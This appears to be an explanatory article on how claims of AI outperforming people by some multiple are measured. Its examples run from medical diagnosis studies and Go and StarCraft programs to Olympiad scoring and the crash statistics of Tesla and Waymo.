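The physicians worked under restrictions they wouldn't face in a clinic. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Medical Economics adds that they had no textbooks and couldn't consult colleagues. The ban on online sources was reasonable because the original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines show AI-generated summaries that might have given hints. But it takes more away from a physician, who is used to looking up rare diseases, than from a language model already trained on much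 of the medical literature.

Another test suggests how much such a ban can matter. Google researchers gave clinicians 302 difficult cases from the same journal and counted how often the right diagnosis was among their ten best guesses. It was there 36.1 percent of the time when they worked without help, 44.4 percent when they could use search, and 51.7 percent when they could use both search and AMIE, Google's medical language model. AMIE alone scored 59.1 percent. Its multiplier was therefore 1.6 over clinicians without help, 1.3 over clinicians with search, and 1.1 over clinicians with both. If search had improved the scores of Microsoft's physicians by the same proportion, MAI-DxO's "four times" would have been about 3.3. This is only a rough guide, because the clinicians in Google's test read the whole case at once.

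Time may have mattered too. The physicians could take as long as they liked, but Nori and colleagues also asked them to finish as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, though these cases had puzzled hospital doctors for days. In practice, a generalist would also have referred many of the patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

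By October 2026 the multiplier had roughly halved. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that a new version of the study, in the journal *Science*, found the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases. DoNews' *微软AI诊断系统MAI-DxO诊断准确率达人类医生1.7倍*, an automatically written news brief, gives scores of 83 percent for the system and 36 percent for the physicians, and a multiplier of 1.7 on common emergency-room cases. If these figures are right, the system was about as accurate as in 2025, and the multiplier fell almost entirely because the human score rose. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that both sets of cases were again simulations.

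### AI alone, or a doctor with an AI?

Most people who defend the role of doctors expect a doctor who uses AI to do better than either would alone. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* disputed this in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, on 17 August 2026. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote it with his colleague Abe Baker-Butler and with Vinod and Neal Khosla, who both have business interests in AI.

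They reviewed the studies published since January 2024 that compared AI with physicians and concluded that AI already matches or beats them at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that AI will probably be ready to do such work on its own in some settings by 2030. They also argued that a doctor who supervises a better AI will tend to worsen its performance.

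A little arithmetic shows when that would happen. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. The doctor corrects a share c of its mistakes but also wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers. Together they are right in this share of cases:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

If a doctor reviewing an AI's answers corrects half of the mistakes but changes 5 percent of the correct answers to wrong ones, an AI that is right 80 percent of the time improves to 86 percent. An AI that is right 95 percent of the time drops to about 93 percent, because it makes few mistakes for the doctor to correct. The break-even accuracy is a = c/(c + f), where c is the share of mistakes corrected and f is the share of correct answers made wrong. Here it is 91 percent. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel making the same argument about an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

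The argument is valid, but the break-even point depends on the conditions. If doctors intervene only when they know something the AI doesn't, such as how the patient looks, f might be 1 percent. The break-even point would then rise to 98 percent, so doctors would improve the results of an AI that is 95 percent accurate.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies used as evidence were simulations rather than blinded experiments and that others contradicted the conclusion (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*). He gave the example of a February 2026 study in which most patients had difficulty getting the expertise they needed from chatbots.

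Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepted that AI will often outperform doctors when given well-chosen facts, but he said patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cited a University of Oxford study in which members of the public read a description of an illness and then asked a chatbot about it. When the researchers gave the description directly to the AI, it identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same AI did so less than 35 percent of the time. The AI and the illnesses were the same, so the drop came from changing who supplied the information.

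Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in a text that Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, published on his own site. They argued that the Oxford participants were go-betweens and not patients. A participant might read about the worst headache of someone's life and type "bad headache", whereas a person who really had that headache would describe it properly. They also cited two studies in which the AI asked the questions itself:

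- Expert physicians rated how well AMIE and human doctors questioned actors who played patients. They gave AMIE favourable ratings 97 percent of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50 percent for the doctors.
- In 461 real online visits, an AI chatted with the patient and recommended a treatment. Physicians then saw the patient and could read the AI's recommendation, but their own recommendations turned out worse than the AI's.

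The reply answers part of the objection. Real patients do know their own pain better than a stranger does, and the second study shows that an AI can collect usable facts outside a simulation. Whyte's contrast between simulations and blinded experiments is too simple, because the AMIE study was both. The actors didn't know whether they were chatting with a doctor or a program. But everyone communicated by text, which is normal for a language model and unusual for a doctor. In the other study, physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them. If many never did, the result is weak evidence of how well doctors and AI work together.

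Emanuel himself told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics. The cardiologist Eric Topol concluded that AI's superiority over doctors "remains unproven". That seems right for medical care as a whole, though it is too cautious for tasks that consist of reading and writing. In an April 2026 experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study*, o1-preview made better diagnoses than practising physicians from a real emergency department's written records alone. On a ward, though, a doctor can also examine the patient, and the notes may omit details that nobody thought worth recording.

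*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article from the medical publisher BMJ, takes a similar position. It accepts that AI alone can beat people who have the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, and compares such tests to licensing exams, which isolate reasoning from the rest of medical practice. Littrell reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (2026) that the AMA and five specialist societies objected again, arguing that calling AI smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise. This objection is more about respect for doctors than about the measurements.

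### Fast hands and unusual opponents

In games, researchers have had to decide whether a program may use physical advantages no human could have. The clearest example is AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both players build and command armies at the same time. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each.

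Other players soon noticed that the conditions were unequal. A human sees only part of the map in detail and has to keep moving the camera, but this version of AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, but an average can hide short bursts. A program could make 50 perfectly aimed actions in one second of battle, which no human could do, and still average below 280 if it then did nothing for ten seconds.

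DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game. This doesn't show exactly how much the camera mattered, because the new version had trained for only about a week and MaNa had already played five games against its predecessor. The final version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in October 2019, kept the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That is 264 a minute, close to the old average, but the cap also rules out the bursts. Under these conditions AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the game's public server. This was a weaker result than beating two professionals without losing a game, but better evidence that AlphaStar relied on good strategy and not just speed.

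An opponent who adapts can hurt a program's results more than a limit on its speed. KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at full strength. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and in early 2023 won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

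Apart from the trick, the attacker plays so weakly that ordinary amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone who doesn't know the trick. A single rating can't represent this circle, because ratings place all players in one order of strength. KataGo's rating reflects games against opponents who try to play good Go, so it poorly predicts results against someone who has studied KataGo's weaknesses.

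In 2024 a team that included Gleave, Pelrine and Wang tested three ways to repair the weakness: training the program on positions with such rings, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Go should be a favourable case for defenders, since the rules never change and the programs are extremely strong on average.

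When somebody gains from the machine's failure, a test can overstate its advantage if those people had no chance to study it. Suppose a filter catches ten times as much fraud as human inspectors in a test on last year's transactions. The criminals who made those transactions had never encountered the filter. Once criminals can try small payments and see which ones get through, the filter's advantage may shrink. Human inspectors are harder to probe this way because criminals can't easily test them thousands of times a night.

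### How many attempts, and who picks the best?

On 19 July 2025, shortly after the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao explained on social media why AI systems' results are hard to compare with students' results. Each country sends six secondary school students to the Olympiad. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with only pen and paper, and they may not talk to each other or to their team leader.

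Tao imagined a team leader who changes these conditions one at a time. The leader might give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, or allow computers, textbooks and the internet. The six students might work together, with hints from the leader whenever they went in a hopeless direction. The leader might also hand in only the best of the six solutions, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if none was good enough. The students would still have written the solutions in every case, but students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under some of these. Tao said he wouldn't comment on AI companies' self-reported results unless the companies had disclosed their method before the competition.

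Handing in the best of six solutions is enough to produce such a jump. Suppose a student has a one-in-three chance of solving each problem. Alone, the student solves two of the six on average, for 14 of 42 points, and goes home without a medal. If six such students try every problem independently and the leader can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (2/3)⁶ = 0.91

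The team then solves about 5.5 problems, for 38 points. The threshold for gold in 2025 was 35.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points in 2025, up from 28 for Google's systems in 2024. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the time limit. The score rose by a factor of only 1.25, which understates the progress because the conditions had also become stricter. They still differed from a student's, since Deep Think could explore several lines of reasoning in parallel.

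One can also build the number of attempts into the score. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to the visual puzzles on which o3 did well, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its makers count every action and compare the total with that of people who were new to the game. Under the rule they introduced at the launch in March 2026, the score for a level is

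score = (h / a)², with a maximum of 1

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by the second-best human. An AI that needs 20 actions where this person needed 10 scores 25 percent. One that needs 100 scores 1 percent, although it used only ten times as many actions. Anyone who reads the 1 percent as "a hundred times worse than humans" has overlooked the square.

Because the score is capped at 100 percent, even an AI that finishes in one action can't score higher, so the test can't support a claim that AI is ten times better than a person. The test also counts actions but not thinking, so an AI may consider each move for an hour, at any expense, without losing a point. That suits a test of how efficiently something learns from experience, but a company paying for the computing time would also want to know the cost.

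### Ability or results?

Whether all these conditions should be equal depends on what the comparison is for. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied his field's old distinction between competence and performance to machines. Competence is what someone knows or can do in principle, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A child who understands a story may still fail a test about it because the question was too long. Similarly, a person and a machine can get different scores because of differences in vision, movement or permitted answers, even if their underlying abilities are alike.

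Firestone therefore recommended "species-fair" comparisons. Researchers can give the machine human limits, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's camera, or give humans the machine's limits. For example, image-recognition programs sometimes give absurd labels to distorted pictures that look meaningless to people, but the programs must choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say "that's just noise". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from labels too, they often picked the same ones as the machine, so the absurd labels don't prove that people and programs see very differently. Where neither kind of limit is possible, each side might need its own version of the task.

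A buyer could argue that there is no need to equalize conditions, because the only useful multiplier compares the human and the machine as they would really work, with all their tools, habits and disadvantages. A warehouse doesn't slow its parcel-sorting machines to the speed of a human arm, and nobody takes away an accountant's calculator to make a comparison fair. If AlphaStar wins games because it acts quickly, that speed is part of what the customer is paying for.

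Both views are reasonable, but they support different claims. Nori and colleagues banned references partly because they wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities", or competence. A hospital choosing between MAI-DxO and its present staff needs to know about performance, so the physicians in the test should have their books, colleagues and software. Competence still matters to a buyer if the conditions are likely to change. If an AI does badly only because it can't open a certain type of file, a small repair might make it much better, but an AI that doesn't understand the work would need a new model.

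For many jobs, a realistic test now lets the human use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares people who have AI help with AI working alone on seven tasks. Each task is to build an AI system for a business, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. A simulated client describes the job vaguely and gives details only when asked. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours, and could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The same model worked alone for up to three hours.

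| Task | People with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone | Multiplier of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Airline customer service | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Making slides | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.93 |

On average, people working with the AI scored slightly higher than the AI alone, unlike the doctors in Emanuel's argument. One reason may be that they asked the client better questions. They uncovered 83 percent of the requirements, compared with 59 percent for Opus 4.8 alone. But only two people did each task, and their scores often differed widely. The AI's average also counts only attempts that produced a working system, so it overstates the AI's performance.

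The machine's tools made a larger difference. On a stricter measure of reliability, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 11.9 percent in Srivastava and colleagues' software and 33.3 percent, or 2.8 times as much, in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Codex didn't have the same budget limit, so some of the gain may come from extra computing. A comparison that names the model but not the software around it omits a condition as important as the physicians' books. AppSci-Bench can show how much a person adds to Opus 4.8's performance, but it also has no group of people who worked without AI, so it can't show how much the model helps them.

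## Are self-driving cars ten times safer than human drivers?

Driving suits a "10x" claim better than most work. Crashes per mile have a true zero, so one rate can be meaningfully divided by another. People and machines also use the same streets, and crash reports exist for both. Tesla and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have both published multipliers. Tesla's "10x" came from comparing two different kinds of crash. Waymo's figures are much more careful and range from about 3 to 19, depending on the city and how severe a crash must be to count.

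### How Tesla got to ten

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. The company's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure at a shareholder meeting that November.

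Reuters examined the calculation in May 2026. Tesla had counted crashes that set off an airbag in cars using FSD or Autopilot, an older and simpler system meant for highways. For human drivers, it used federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed. A car with a broken wheel needs towing even if the impact was too gentle to set off an airbag, so the human count included many milder crashes. On these definitions, Teslas travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average driver.

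The same federal data also include airbag crashes. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and former government statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the multiplier fell to about 3. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed. Benedetti said this didn't mean FSD was three times safer, because Tesla's method had several other faults.

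### A newer car, an easier road and a person at the wheel

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car 12.8. Nearly all carmakers have recently added features such as automatic emergency braking, so part of Tesla's advantage is that its cars are newer. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by the Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman, uses figures from a report Tesla published in November 2025, apparently for highways, to show how large that part may be. Cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 5.9 times as far as the average American car, which went 1.5 million. But Teslas that people drove themselves, with the active safety features on, went 5 million miles, so FSD was only 1.8 times better. This comparison also avoids the mismatch between airbag and tow-truck crash counts, since Tesla counts the crashes in both groups.

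Crashes are rarer per mile on highways, where Tesla's customers mostly use FSD. Tesla's baseline for human drivers is a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. A system exactly as safe as the average driver on each kind of road would look twice as safe overall if 90 percent of its miles were on highways, compared with 30 percent of the average driver's. Those percentages are invented, but the Autopilot miles in Tesla's original figure also made it look better. In November 2025 Tesla began reporting the two kinds of road separately, which helps, although Koopman couldn't tell which roads Tesla classed as highways.

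FSD also has a human supervisor. If it would have caused 20 crashes over some distance and drivers prevented 19 of them by grabbing the wheel, the record shows only one crash. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, and many avoid using such systems in complicated traffic. Tesla is therefore comparing people who use FSD with people who don't. If both groups drove similar cars on similar roads, this would measure how much FSD improves drivers' safety, but it still wouldn't show how safe FSD would be alone.

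Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or during the five seconds before. Federal rules require carmakers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after such a system switches off. Tesla says five seconds covers the time a driver needs to notice a danger and take control. Koopman replies that a surprised driver can need much longer. If a driver takes control eight seconds before hitting a wall, Tesla doesn't attribute the crash to FSD, even if FSD had steered towards the wall. A 30-second window, however, can include crashes that FSD had nothing to do with.

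Some crashes are missing from Tesla's data. The cars send collision reports automatically, and a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

More miles wouldn't fix any of these faults. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, cars using FSD in North America had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. Chance would change a count that large by only about 7 percent either way. Almost all the doubt about Tesla's multiplier comes from what to count and whom to compare with. Most of the faults favour FSD, so even 1.8 may be too high. Koopman thinks a fair comparison could show either that switching FSD on makes driving more dangerous or that it doesn't.

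### Seven, nine or two?

At the November 2025 meeting, Musk showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes", a reduction by a factor of about seven. Tesla had stopped counting Autopilot but was still comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If matching the crash types reduces this figure as much as it reduced the original one, the factor falls from seven to about two. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions by November 2026.

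Tesla gives much lower figures on its *Article 39* page, which presents evidence for a European exemption and divides FSD's collision rate by that of a baseline group. EVwire lists the resulting reductions in major collisions for North America in 2025 as 44.7 percent on highways (a multiplier of 1.8), 68.8 percent on arterial roads (3.2), 49.6 percent on urban roads (2.0) and 40.3 percent on local streets (1.7). These figures are most likely lower than "nine times" because of the baseline, since EVwire describes other results in the same evidence as comparisons with people driving Teslas with active safety features on.

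On 16 June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated the seven-times and ten-times safety claims, whether it had requested the data behind them, and why it let Tesla black out the details of its crash reports (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They requested answers by 6 July. They also pointed out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage.

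NHTSA had recently described its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The FTC declined to comment, and Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

### Robotaxis that bump into things at 1 mph

Comparing different kinds of crashes can also make a machine look worse than it is. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, February 2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so by that estimate the robotaxis crashed four times as often. Compared with a figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, which Gioino attributes to NHTSA, they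 crashed more than eight times as often.

But the robotaxi count includes two cars that backed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, which few people would report, and another that was standing still when it and a bus collided. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 percent of the crashes that self-driving companies reported between 2021 and 2024. If that share held for Tesla, about 3 of the 14 crashes would remain, and "eight times worse" would become about twice as bad. Three crashes are too few to be sure of even that, and the cars had human safety monitors on board.

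Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. By the end of September, its robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles without them and had 24 crashes, by Motorhead's count. A remote operator was steering in three of them. Motorhead mentions one crash that injured someone. Average drivers would have been in six or seven injury crashes over the same distance if Waymo's estimate for Austin is right, so the robotaxis look safer than people on this metric. But one injury crash is far too few to calculate a multiplier, and Tesla's cars may drive on easier streets than Waymo's.

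The crash count for Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, is even harder to interpret. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the service's first two months, but nobody can tell whether that is many or few without the number of miles driven.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on board to prevent crashes, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. To estimate how often people would have crashed over the same distance, Waymo starts with police records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, then limits them to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

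It then adjusts for neighbourhoods. Dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile, and robotaxis spend a lot of time there, so it weights each area by the miles Waymo drives in it. It compares human drivers and Waymo cars on the same outcomes, such as crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle involved, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

The count of human injury crashes needs another correction because people don't report all of them. Some drivers keep quiet to avoid higher insurance premiums, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, whereas a robotaxi company that did so would risk trouble with its regulator. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 percent of human injury crashes never reach the police, which would make the true number about 1.5 times the recorded one (1/0.68). Without this correction, Waymo's multiplier for injury crashes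 would be 3.8 instead of 5.6. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, so those multipliers may be slightly low.

Waymo designed its method to follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of recommended practices for comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. Waymo's researchers helped write the checklist, but IIHS also uses it, and it is on its way to becoming an international standard.

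The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. In its example, one automated system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for human drivers, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for human drivers. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 percent fewer.

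Waymo also warns against comparing crashed vehicles with crashes. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's record is a count of its crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the human crash rate would make a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous.

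Waymo reports its results as percentage reductions. If r is the reduction as a fraction, then

multiplier = 1 / (1 − r)

An 80 percent reduction is a multiplier of 5, a 90 percent reduction is 10, and a 95 percent reduction is 20. When the reduction is close to 100 percent, a small change in the percentage changes the multiplier a lot.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction | Multiplier |
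|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 94.8% | 19 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 81.7% | 5.5 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82.1% | 5.6 |
| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90.1% | 10 |
| Any injury, Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87.4% | 7.9 |
| Any injury, Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 83.9% | 6.2 |
| Any injury, Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71.1% | 3.5 |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65.3% | 2.9 |

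Measured by crashes that cause any injury, Waymo is at least ten times safer than human drivers only in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers there have more of these crashes. Waymo's rate varies between cities by a factor of less than 2, while the human rate varies by a factor of 3.4. Waymo would be 3.7 times safer in San Francisco if human drivers there had the same rate as those in Los Angeles.

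The multiplier depends even more on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes where average drivers would have been in 404, a multiplier of 27. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a multiplier of only 1.9. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead but has little control over whether the car behind hits it. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 11 times less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 1.7 times less often.

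### Three crashes where people would have had 58

The multiplier of 19 for serious injuries is the most impressive, but it is based on only three crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer such crashes than average drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8 percent. That implies about 58 expected crashes (55/0.948) and 3 actual ones. One more crash would have lowered the multiplier to 14.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 29.

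The usual way to describe this uncertainty is the Poisson distribution, which applies to rare events that happen independently. If a fleet should have λ crashes on average over some distance, the probability that it has exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

For three observed crashes, the exact 95 percent confidence interval has two ends. At the lower one, λ is so small that three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

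1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ = 0.62

At the upper end, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, so λ = 8.77

Three crashes are therefore compatible with a long-run average of 0.62 to 8.77 crashes over this distance. Dividing the 58 expected crashes by these limits gives a range of 6.6 to 94 for the multiplier.

This interval treats the 58 as exact. Random variation in the human data barely matters, because people drive billions of miles in these cities. But an error in the method, such as a poor adjustment for neighbourhoods, could shift the whole interval. Waymo also doesn't count a crash in this category until it has the police report, so a single late report could noticeably change the result.

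Waymo may well be at least ten times safer than human drivers for serious injuries, but three crashes don't prove it. A fleet exactly ten times safer would average 5.8 such crashes over this distance, and it would have three or fewer about 17 percent of the time. If the benchmark is right, the data do rule out a multiplier as low as 3 or 4.

Small crash counts can also make the multiplier change sharply even if the cars stay the same. According to Gioino, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 91 percent when Waymo had driven 127 million miles, which is a multiplier of 11. By June 2026, the multiplier had risen to 19. The cars may have improved, but chance could also explain the increase.

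The figure for any injury is much more certain, because it is based on about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The same calculation gives an interval from 4.8 to 6.5. On this metric, across all five cities, Waymo is clearly safer than the average driver, but by clearly less than a factor of ten.

### A second count

IIHS, which insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars travelled about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues removed the robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported to the police, rather than adding human drivers' unreported crashes. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its doors. They usually settled disagreements by a two-to-one vote.

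This left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The human rate is 3.2 times as high (95 percent interval 2.5 to 4). For crashes with injuries, the multiplier is about 5.3 (interval roughly 3 to 9). That is close to Waymo's 5.6, but the results for single cities are quite different.

| Injury crashes | Human rate, Waymo's estimate | Multiplier | Human rate, IIHS | Multiplier |
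|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 10 | 1.27 | 4.1 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 3.5 | 1.33 | 5.3 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.9 | 1.73 | 4.4 |

San Francisco has the highest multiplier in Waymo's data and the lowest in IIHS's. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's human rates are a little under 1.5 times those of IIHS, which is about what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. In San Francisco they are more than five times as high, and would still be about 3.6 times as high without that correction.

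Most of the difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, while Waymo gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a car that drives downtown should be compared with people who drive there. But it makes the "ten times" figure for San Francisco depend heavily on one adjustment. The weakness of the IIHS figures is that they are based on only a handful of Waymo injury crashes in each city.

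### Too few deaths to count

A serious criticism of Waymo's claims concerns deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's fault. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this was a higher death rate than that of American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles for every death.

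This calculation makes the mistake Waymo warns about, because it counts a crash between a Waymo and another car fully against Waymo but counts a crash between two human drivers once for the miles of both. In the IIHS data, which allow a better comparison, 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, which gives a multiplier of 1.4. The Poisson interval is 0.4 to 12, so Waymo could be more than twice as dangerous as human drivers or ten times safer.

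Both sides accept that nobody can settle this yet. Koopman told Zipper that Waymo would need about two billion miles for a clear comparison, more than seven times what it had driven by June 2026. Trent Victor, Waymo's head of safety research, agreed that there was not enough mileage to judge deaths separately. Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries, which are more common. This is sensible as long as the two fall together, but they might not if robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, as Henry Liu of the University of Michigan suspects.

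### Company data, empty cars and new software

Liu also objects that Waymo decides what to publish, and he told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of any company's cars. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report its crashes to NHTSA, that its researchers publish in peer-reviewed journals, and that anyone can download its mileage and crash lists and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study, which came out six months after Zipper's article, is closer to the analysis Liu wanted, but it used Waymo's own mileage figures. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for a similar study.

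Robotaxis also drive empty for much of the day, with no occupants to injure. Koopman estimated the effect by supposing that a robotaxi carries one person half the time and nobody the other half, an average of 0.5 people. An ordinary taxi also carries a driver, so it averages 1.5. Even if both crashed equally often, the robotaxi would have a third as many occupants to injure. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car.

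Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is on board. The second point is convincing because the multipliers for airbags and injuries are almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.6. If empty seats explained most of the advantage, the multiplier for airbags would be much lower than the one for injuries.

The vehicle-age problem in Tesla's figures also affects Waymo, whose cars are newer than average. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, checked this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Comparing Waymo with newer cars reduces its advantage from 12.5x to 10x, so vehicle age explains some of the advantage but not most of it.

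A harder problem is that the software keeps changing. Waymo's figures combine every version it has used. Koopman thinks companies should start counting again after each major update, because a bad one could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The company says it tests every release before use and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each part. The combined multiplier describes past performance well, but it predicts the next version's safety only if Waymo's testing catches the serious faults.

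Even a correct per-mile multiplier doesn't determine how many people get hurt, because cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more. Zipper calculates that if self-driving cars were 20 percent safer and total driving grew by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo responds that its crash rates are more than 80 percent lower, so driving would have to increase by over 80 percent to cancel the benefit. This understates Waymo's case, because at a fifth of the human crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive five times as far as the cars they replaced, an increase of 400 percent, to bring crashes back to their old level.

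## What happens when tenfold productivity claims are tested?

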